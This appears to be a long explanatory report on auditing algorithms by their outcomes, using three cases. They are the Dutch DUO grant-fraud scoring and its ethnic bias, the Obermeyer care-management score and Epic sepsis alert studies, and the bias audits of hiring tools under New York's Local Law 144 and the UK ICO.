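The gap between students with a non-European background and those with a Dutch background tripled when staff made their selection. Among students whom the formula had scored as high risk, staff selected about 11.5% of those with a non-European background and about 2% of those with a Dutch one. Among students with lower scores, staff selected those with a non-European background at 1.8 times the rate of those with a Dutch one.

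The totals also allow a rough estimate of the score's own effect. If staff had selected the same share of every ethnic group within each risk band (high, lower and unknown), they would have selected students with a non-European background about 1.7 times as often as everyone else. They actually selected them about six times as often. The score probably contributed somewhat more than this estimate suggests, because the bands are broad and staff worked down their lists from the highest score, but it can hardly explain the whole gap. Even in the very-high category, only 43.5% of students had a non-European background, compared with 73.9% of the high-risk students whom staff selected.

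In 2019, students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than Dutch students to get a high score (a ratio of 0.9), yet staff selected them 3.6 times as often. The low ratio came from students born outside Europe, many of whom had no known parental address and so scored 0. The children of non-European migrants were still over-represented in the high score categories. An auditor who had the formula and the ethnic data but no record of whom staff selected might well have cleared the system that year.

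The totals show where the gap grew but not why. Staff followed written instructions that, among other things, excluded student houses from home visits. NL Times reports that students with a migration background were less likely to live in student houses. The instructions also steered staff towards students living near their parents, although distance was already part of the score. Students who shared a postcode with their parents had 3.7 times the average score but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit.

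Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice among individual officials, though it did not investigate how the gap in selection arose. But according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, PwC reported that it was already known in 2010 that DUO staff mainly selected vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name" for visits. This was before the scoring began, and rules about student houses do not easily explain it. An auditor would need the staff's case notes, or data on each student's housing, to separate prejudice from the effect of those rules.

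### Did the results of the visits justify the selection?

DUO found misuse in 38.9% of the students selected in 2014, compared with 3.6% of the random sample. This looked like good evidence that its approach worked.

DUO found misuse in about 60% of the visited students with a non-European background and about 17% of the other students it visited. By the calibration measure, the selection process was not too hard on the first group and was, if anything, too lenient. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of findings in this group mostly to excessive checking, which explains the number of findings but not why a more significant share of visits found misuse.

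Misuse may really have been more common among the students with a non-European background whom staff selected, or the findings may have been unreliable. DUO only had to show that misuse was probable, sometimes from conversations with neighbours, and the student then had to disprove it. Students won one in four court cases. But DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin, which is mild evidence that its findings were no less reliable for one group than another. The random samples could have settled the matter if they had been much larger.

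A real difference in misuse between groups would not by itself have made the checks lawful, because DUO also had to justify its criteria. Privacy-Web's *DUO discrimineerde met risicoscore fraudeaanpak* reports that the Dutch data protection authority found no objective justification. The 3.0 in the table means that inspectors were three times as likely to visit a student with a non-European background and find nothing wrong, and this holds whichever group misused the grant more.

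### Searching for a disadvantaged group without protected data

Most organisations can't easily arrange a match of this kind, and EU law limits their use of ethnic data. Holstege and colleagues therefore audited the DUO formula again with a tool that uses no protected data. The tool sorts people into clusters and looks for one that gets unusually bad results, in this case a high share of high-risk scores. It works as follows:

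1. Set aside 20% of the students for testing and put all the others in one cluster.
2. Take the cluster in which results vary most and split it into two groups of students with similar education, age and distance from their parents.
3. Keep the split if both groups are large enough, and repeat until no further split is possible.
4. Assign each student who was set aside to the most similar cluster, and test whether that cluster's share of high-risk scores differs from everyone else's.

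The clusters have to be tested on students who weren't used to build them, because a search for groups with different results will find some even in random noise. When Holstege and colleagues simulated data with no bias, the clusters still differed substantially in the data used to build them, but not in data held back. They also corrected for the number of tests, since each extra cluster adds another chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, so with three clusters a 5% threshold becomes about 1.7% for each. This makes real differences harder to detect.

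The data covered 298,882 students, 248,649 from 2014 and 50,233 from 2019. After removing those with an unknown risk category, the researchers ran the tool on each year separately. It produced three clusters for 2014:

| Students typical of the cluster | Size | High risk | Non-European background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
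| Students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Vocational students living near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The difference also appeared among the students set aside, where 49.5% of the worst-scoring cluster were high risk, compared with 14.0% of everyone else. For 2019, the tool found two clusters. In one, 46% of students were high risk and an estimated 36% were non-European. In the other, the shares were 17% and 14%. The ethnic estimates come from the Statistics Netherlands totals, which the researchers used only to check the clusters afterwards.

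The worst-scoring cluster does match the known disparity, but only loosely, so it would be a poor substitute for data on ethnicity. In 2014, about 41% of the students in the cluster had a non-European background, and they were only about a third of all scored students with that background.

This was also a fairly easy test. The tool built its clusters from the same three facts that the formula used, so it largely reconstructed the formula, and anyone could have predicted the worst-scoring cluster from the scoring table. The team already knew which group to expect, and four of the seven authors work at Algorithm Audit, which offers the tool. The clusters also depend on the settings. In an earlier trial by Algorithm Audit on the 2014 data, the worst-scoring cluster consisted entirely of MBO 3-4 students.

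A more serious limitation is that the researchers applied the tool to the scores and not to the staff's selection, where most of the disparity arose. They chose the scores because DUO had established the actual outcome for only 3,179 students in 2014.

Holstege and colleagues say that the tool cannot establish unlawful discrimination and should be a starting point for human experts. Vocational students are not a protected group, so someone has to suspect the link with ethnic origin and investigate it. The tool will also miss a disadvantaged group whose members don't stand out on any of the recorded variables. But it needs only decision records and is free to use, so it could be a cheap way for a regulator to find systems whose records are worth matching with national statistics.

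### Why nobody noticed for a decade

An auditor who had only the formula could have calculated anyone's score and seen that it favoured university students who had moved far away. To predict the effect on different ethnic groups, the auditor would also have needed figures on where students of different origins live and study. In 2014, students with a non-European background made up 63.3% of students in MBO 1-2 and 13.2% of those at university. They made up 42.1% of students living within a kilometre of their parents and 11.1% of those living more than 50 kilometres away. They also tended to be older, which lowered their scores, so data were needed to establish that age did not cancel out the effects of education level and distance. Nor could the auditor have learned from the formula what staff did with the scores.

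The criteria had appeared publicly in letters to parliament and in court judgments since 2012. Yet Algorithm Audit found no sign that parliament, the ministry, government auditors, journalists, lawyers or campaign groups had warned DUO about the risk of bias. Publishing a rule apparently does little good unless someone has both a reason and the data to check its effects.

DUO looked into discrimination in 2019, after a scandal over false fraud accusations against parents who received childcare benefits. But it checked only for direct discrimination, found none and apparently never considered indirect discrimination. Advalvas, the magazine of VU Amsterdam, reports that when journalists later asked how DUO knew its checks weren't discriminatory, the agency was bemused, since inspectors never selected students by surname or ethnicity. Not recording migration background probably made the agency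 feel safe, but it also meant that nobody could use DUO's own records to prove it wrong. According to DutchNews.nl's *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded* (2024), the pattern became public only when journalists pooled the experience of 32 lawyers.

### Apology and repayment

Education minister Robbert Dijkgraaf stopped the risk profiling in 2023 and told DUO to check students at random. On 1 March 2024, two months before the matched figures existed, he apologised for indirect discrimination on the basis of PwC's report. When the figures arrived, he told parliament that the bias seemed even stronger than the government had thought.

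In November 2024, his successor, Eppo Bruins, set aside 61 million euros to refund about 10,000 students. Of this, 47 million was for fines and reclaimed grants and 14 million was for the cost of repaying them, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Repayment of unjust DUO fines could take years* (2025). In 2026, the government added compensation of up to 2,000 euros per student and reserved 80 million euros for it, according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*. For comparison, the government estimated in 2011 that grant misuse cost a few dozen million euros a year.

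A state commission on discrimination recommended in June 2026 that the government stop all data-driven profiling and check people at random or check everyone. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports the commission's argument that these methods carry less risk of discrimination and are easier to explain. They are also much less efficient, since at the 2014 rates random checks would uncover about one case in every 28 checks, compared with one in every two or three under the old system. DUO is developing a new detection system, and education minister Rianne Letschert has promised an independent review before it is used.

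## Two hospital algorithms, judged by what happened to patients

Rotterdam learned the truth only about the people it investigated. Hospitals keep diagnoses, test results and bills for nearly all their patients, whether or not an algorithm flagged them, so an auditor can compare a patient's score with what later happened to the patient. Researchers did this with two proprietary American systems and did not need to see inside either model. In 2019 they reported racial bias in a score that selects patients for extra care, and in 2021 they reported that a widely used sepsis alert missed most cases.

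### Sicker patients with the same score

Many American health systems offer patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial risk scores to decide who gets them. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most common scores, as used at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

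The researchers had scores from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. They matched each score to the patient's diagnoses, laboratory results, blood pressure readings and insurance claims for the year the score was supposed to predict. They also knew which data the model used and what its developers had trained it to predict, information that ordinary decision records might not include.

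If the score measured need, patients with the same score should have been about equally ill. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Physical measurements also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. These measurements are a useful check because a count of diagnoses can miss illnesses in people who see doctors less often.

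The cause was the model's target. The developers had trained it to predict a patient's medical costs in the coming year, as a stand-in for the care the patient would need. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of them had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, including transport, work, childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. An accurate forecast of costs therefore understated how ill Black patients were, even though the model did not use race as an input.

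### Why the usual checks would have passed it

An auditor who tested how well the model predicted cost, its own target, would have found very little wrong. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was well calibrated for both groups when the outcome was cost. This check was standard in the industry. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted costs.

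Selection rates would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so they scored above that cutoff about 1.6 times as often as white patients. An auditor applying the four-fifths rule would have concluded that white patients were at a disadvantage. That comparison ignores that the Black patients were sicker to begin with.

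The model's parameters would not have exposed the problem either, since the model was predicting what its developers had built it to predict. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe this as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They want auditors to ask who chose the target and what the alternatives were. That seems right, and it takes little work, because a line of documentation can reveal the target. But to show that the target is a bad one, an auditor needs an independent measure of what the system is meant to achieve, in this case health.

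The same mistake can occur wherever developers predict what is easy to record. Obermeyer and colleagues give the examples of policing models that predict recorded crime, which partly reflects where the police look, and hiring models that predict supervisors' ratings.

### How much a better target would help

The study's best-known figure is that correcting the bias would raise Black patients' share of those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers got this figure from a simulation in which they compared white patients just above the cutoff for automatic identification with Black patients just below it, and swapped the two whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They continued until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill.

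Ragnedda and Ruiu attribute the whole increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. That overstates what a new target would achieve, because the swaps used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which isn't available when a model makes its prediction. For a more realistic estimate, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target, and tested them on patients held out of the training data.

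| What the new model predicted | Share of all costs among its top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions among its top 3% | Black patients among its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled Black patients' share. But the new model identified fewer of the most expensive patients, which matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money. So the choice of target is partly a decision about what the programme is for, and an auditor can't settle it with statistics.

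Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health in each band.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. At equal scores, the Black patients in that data had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a prediction target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build on this in a future version. The experiment is good evidence that the problem was fixable, but checking the scores that hospitals use today would require repeating the comparison on recent records.

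### A sepsis alert that missed two thirds of cases

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in an American hospital has it. Early treatment saves lives. More than half of American hospitals use health record software from Epic Systems, which also sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic developed the original version using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

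Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. They compared the scores with a definition of sepsis based on federal surveillance criteria, diagnostic codes and clinical signs. A score of 6 or more counted as an alert. Their published totals give the following picture:

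| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and 12% of those alerts were right. Staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. If they had reassessed patients at every alert, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 assessments per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

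The researchers also calculated the model's AUC (area under the curve), a common summary of accuracy. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. The AUC was 0.63 in Michigan, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

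Epic's calculations may have been correct given how it defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It also dated the start of sepsis by when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict the cases that clinicians recognise. This target was also badly chosen, but it led to poor warnings for patients generally rather than a gap between groups.

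### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the alert threshold of 6 was too low for most uses. It said 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, but doctors and nurses on the wards would want a higher threshold. Epic also said that hospitals are supposed to tune the system before using it. But Michigan Medicine had chosen 6 itself, within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but the system would have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The AUC would have stayed the same, because it takes account of every possible threshold.

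Epic's better argument, reported by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, was that the model is meant to find patients whom clinicians overlook. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 alerts. Whether the model is worth the interruptions depends on how many of the 183 would have been treated sooner and how many other warnings tired staff would have ignored. The Michigan data don't show either number.

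Epic also denied that its model was secret. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes its statement that the full formula is available to administrators at hospitals that use it. This makes the case more useful as evidence about access, because hospitals could apparently read the formula for years but could not have learned from it that the model would miss two thirds of the cases in Michigan.

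### How early the warnings came

A sepsis warning has little value if it arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) used order times from 77,582 Michigan hospital stays to measure how much of the model's accuracy came from late scores.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
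|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that staff were testing for or treating sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

On the strictest test, the model did slightly worse than chance. It used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, so some of its apparent skill probably came from detecting that a doctor was already worried. The strictest test is harsh in one respect, because less information about a patient is available early in the stay, but that is also when a warning would be most useful.

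An auditor can therefore get an excellent result or a very poor one from the same records, depending on which scores the auditor counts. To choose sensibly, the auditor needs the time of each score, test and treatment. A regulator that requests only the highest score and the final diagnosis could not repeat this analysis.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It replaced the original formula with a model built from decision trees, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic also changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus.

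*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Depending on the site, the old version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and the new one 0.82 to 0.92, which this time was in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13–26% of the new version's alerts were right, compared with 7–14% of the old version's. The researchers found no sign that the new version worked disproportionately badly for any group by age, sex, race or ethnicity.

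Most alerts were still false. The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. The model also needs a blood count to give reliable scores in the first hour. In Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the definition in that hour but had no blood count, so the researchers had to exclude them.

As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the improved version and more than 100 organisations still used the original. A regulator auditing a particular hospital would have to ask which version the hospital runs, how it retrained the model and what threshold it uses.

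The results also depend on how sepsis is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts and found AUCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 under three established definitions. The mix of patients mattered even more. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and most of those patients are fairly easy to give a low score. Under the consensus definition, the AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

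Even the consensus definition of sepsis may be a poor target. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports that 153 surveyed clinicians would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patients met the definition.

### When the alert changes the outcome

All these tests compare a score with what happened to the patient, but once clinicians can see the score, it affects what happens. This is the main weakness of auditing a deployed system by outcomes, and it can make the system look worse or better than it is.

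Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will develop sepsis if nobody sees the model's alerts. The model flags 200 patients, including 60 of those 100.

| What clinicians do | Sepsis cases in the records | Cases the model caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't see the alerts | 100 | 60% | 30% |
| They treat flagged patients early and prevent 30 cases | 70 | 43% | 15% |
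| They prevent none, but test and treat 20 more flagged patients, who then count as sepsis cases | 120 | 67% | 40% |

In the second row, the alert has prevented sepsis in 30 people, but the records make it look half as precise as it is. The third row can occur because the consensus definition depends partly on what clinicians do, since an infection counts as suspected when staff take a culture and give antibiotics. If an alert prompts staff to do both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the patient is recorded as a sepsis case and the alert is counted as a success.

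Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They checked whether sepsis had become more or less common after the new version arrived and found no significant change at any site. That is reassuring but far from conclusive, because extra diagnoses could offset prevented cases. Each site had also used the old version's alerts, so there was no recent period without alerts to compare with.

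The care-management study faced a similar risk. If the programme had made its patients much healthier, they would have looked as though they had never needed it. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks that ruled out a large effect of this kind, and only 1.3% of their observations came from enrolled patients anyway.

### Ways to get a cleaner comparison

The simplest remedy is for the hospital, the provider or the auditor to run the model on records from before the system went live and compare the scores with outcomes that no alert could have influenced. This requires a working copy of the model or a provider willing to supply the scores, so it is no longer purely an output audit. The results may not hold for current patients if the patient population or treatments have changed.

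Silent running avoids the problem of old data. The system scores current patients, but nobody treating them sees the result. Dutta and colleagues did this at nine hospitals for almost six months in 2024, storing the hidden scores in patients' records, before their health system decided whether to use the alert. Silent running is probably the best way to measure accuracy, and a regulator could reasonably ask for it before launch. It is much harder after launch. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have liked to test both versions silently but could not, because the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

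If a system has to go live, the deployer can introduce it in stages, ideally in random order, with some wards or hospitals starting months before others. An auditor can then compare deaths or time to treatment between places that have the alert and places still waiting for it. This measures whether the system helps patients, which matters more than its accuracy because staff may ignore an accurate alert or save lives when a mediocre one prompts them to look again. The comparison needs many patients and takes time, since deaths from sepsis are a small share of all hospital stays.

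There is some evidence of benefit. MetroHealth in Cleveland ran a randomised trial of a sepsis warning in its emergency department to see whether patients got antibiotics sooner, and Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* presents the results as favourable. Epic has also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which associated Epic's system with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. This association is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because hospitals that adopt an alert often improve their sepsis care in other ways at the same time.

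### American oversight since then

Singh called for more regulation in 2021, and federal agencies have since acted, mostly on classification and disclosure. The Food and Drug Administration's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support classifies software that warns of time-critical conditions, such as sepsis, as a medical device. A 2024 federal rule on health record software required developers to tell customers how they built and tested their predictive tools. That should help hospitals ask better questions, but Epic had already given customers accuracy figures for its original model, and the model did not match them in Michigan. In December 2025, the federal health department proposed dropping the disclosure requirement.

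A separate civil rights rule from 2024 required health care organisations that receive federal money to look for decision tools that use traits such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce any resulting discrimination. The rule also prohibits discrimination through decision tools in general. But a hospital that searched only for tools that used race as an input would have missed the care-management score.

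## Hiring tools in New York and Britain

An employer never learns how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job, so audits of hiring tools mostly compare selection rates between groups of applicants. New York City requires employers to publish such a comparison every year, based on an audit by an outside firm. Britain's data protection regulator instead inspected the companies that make the tools, and looked mainly at how they handled applicants' data.

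### Whom New York's law covers

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began to enforce it in July 2023. The law bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also post a summary of the results on their website and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that responsibility falls on the deployer rather than the provider, although the provider may arrange an audit of its own tool.

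The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the provider or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

The law covers screening at any stage of hiring or promotion, but only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this narrowly, requiring that the employer rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Whether an employer needs an audit can therefore depend on weights that applicants cannot see. An employer that gives a score 55% of the weight and an interview 45% needs one, but an employer that uses the same tool and reverses those weights does not.

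### How auditors calculate the ratios

For a tool that passes or rejects people, the auditor calculates impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. These rows come from DCWP's own invented example, in which an employer screens CVs to decide whom to interview:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
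| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.98 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Many tools give a score and let the employer choose the cutoff. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates the share of each group above it, called the scoring rate. In DCWP's second example, a tool scores 168 people for "culture fit". The scoring rate is 54.3% for men and 44.7% for women, a ratio of 0.82. But only 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. An audit by sex alone would have missed this gap, although the groups are so small that the ratio is very uncertain.

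The median is a poor cutoff because few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.00. If the employer interviews the 100 people with the highest scores, and 70 of them are men, the selection rates are 7% for men and 3% for women, and the ratio is 0.43. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) recommends that auditors measure disparities across the whole range of scores.

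### When auditors may use invented applicants

Audits must normally use historical data, meaning records of how the tool assessed real candidates. Several employers may pool their records, even if they hire for different jobs. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. The ratios it publishes may therefore have little to do with its own hiring.

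If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead but must explain why and say where the data came from. DCWP has not defined statistical significance or set any standard for test data. It also forbids auditors to infer applicants' sex or race, so an employer that never asked applicants for this information may end up with an audit based on test data about fictional applicants.

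About 16% of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected relied on test data. In some, the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores favour a group only by chance, so ratios calculated from them give no information about the tool. In others, the test data gave every group an identical selection rate.

### The four-fifths rule and what the law leaves out

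Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool without violating that law. Discrimination remains illegal under other laws, and DCWP refers such complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. In practice, people judge the ratios by the four-fifths rule, which sets a threshold of 0.8, although the federal employment regulator has called it merely a rule of thumb.

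The rule takes no account of sample size. In the first example above, Native American women fail it at 0.79, but if the employer had selected one more of the 17, their ratio would have been 0.90. The auditor could have omitted their ratio, because DCWP allows this for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Small groups can also distort the other groups' ratios, because every group is compared with the one that has the highest rate. With 14 combinations of sex and race, that may well be a small group whose rate is high by chance.

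Disparities can also build up over several steps, even if each step passes the test on its own. If women pass a CV screen at 0.85 times the rate of men, and then a scored video interview at 0.85 times the rate of the remaining men, their overall pass rate is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72 times that of men.

The required calculations do not cover age, disability or pregnancy. They also do not test validity, meaning whether people with high scores do the job better. A tool that scored applicants at random would be useless to the employer and unfair to good candidates, but with enough applicants it would produce excellent ratios.

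### What employers published

In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Among the 267 advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

These low numbers do not show that 95% of employers were breaking the law, because an employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have an audit that it has not made public. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One employer had published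 an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

Employers also have a good reason not to publish bad results. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, and a low ratio could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. Of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues found, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and never posted it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began. This is decent evidence that the published results are better than average, though it cannot show by how much.

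Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports published up to November 2024. They covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the much lower figure in the earlier study, because each audit contains many ratios. The earlier reports averaged about 30 each, and if 2.3% of ratios are low and scattered at random, about half of such reports will contain at least one. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

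Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants, and in several the unknowns far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to a single group:

selected ÷ (applicants + unknown) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

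DCWP's first example has 250 applicants whose sex or race is unknown. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 ÷ 640 = 27%, and the ratio would drop from 0.84 to 0.51. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27. In the real audits that gave the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on the worst assumption. That assumption is extreme, but if the unknown applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, the figure would be 28%, which is still a lot of uncertainty that the published ratios don't show.

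### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP relied on complaints, and according to Hoodline (2026) it had received only two about these tools. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to complain, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the matter up with the employer.

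Better call handling would help, but applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know about. American employment law generally has the same weakness. In *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) describe the federal employment regulator as almost completely reactive, whereas financial regulators inspect lenders routinely.

DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how employers had posted the results. DCWP had made little use of its own investigation procedures or of the city's technology office, which could have supplied expertise.

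All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Neither DCWP nor the Comptroller's staff could learn anything from them about employers that had published nothing, which probably include the worst offenders. Because employers decide for themselves whether they are covered, the official evidence has the same weakness as the academic studies. To get around this, an inspector would have to ask employers which tools they use and how much weight they give the scores.

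Sources disagree on whether DCWP can investigate proactively. Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no such power. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI Consulting sells these audits, report the Comptroller's view that the law allows proactive enforcement but the city rarely uses it. DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to make more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to search for violations beyond complaints or to study why there were so few complaints. DCWP also said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this gives little reassurance because it had hardly looked.

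The city may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes more aggressive enforcement by DCWP in general under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff.

### Britain inspects the providers

New York City has little power over software companies based elsewhere. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, can go directly to the provider. Between August 2023 and May 2024, it audited several companies that make tools for finding, screening and selecting candidates. The audits did not cover generative AI or tools that process biometric data, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Audit on AI Recruitment Tools*.

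The companies took part voluntarily. The ICO can compel an audit but seldom does. Its guide to AI audits describes a process that is fairly gentle on the company. The ICO and the company agree on the scope, which can include accuracy, discrimination and human review. ICO staff read policies and technical documents, interview employees on a schedule that the company draws up, look at examples of how the system processes personal data, and sometimes test the company's controls. The inspection takes three to five days, and the ICO warns that its findings cannot be conclusive.

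Even so, the inspectors learned things that no impact ratio would show. BCLP's *AI Tools in Recruitment* (2024) reports that some tools guessed candidates' sex and ethnicity from their names. Some let recruiters filter out people with particular protected characteristics. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Audit of AI Recruitment Tools* adds that some companies collected personal data they did not need. According to A&O Shearman's *UK ICO makes recommendations on AI in recruitment*, many providers monitored accuracy and bias and corrected problems, but others had not tested accuracy at all.

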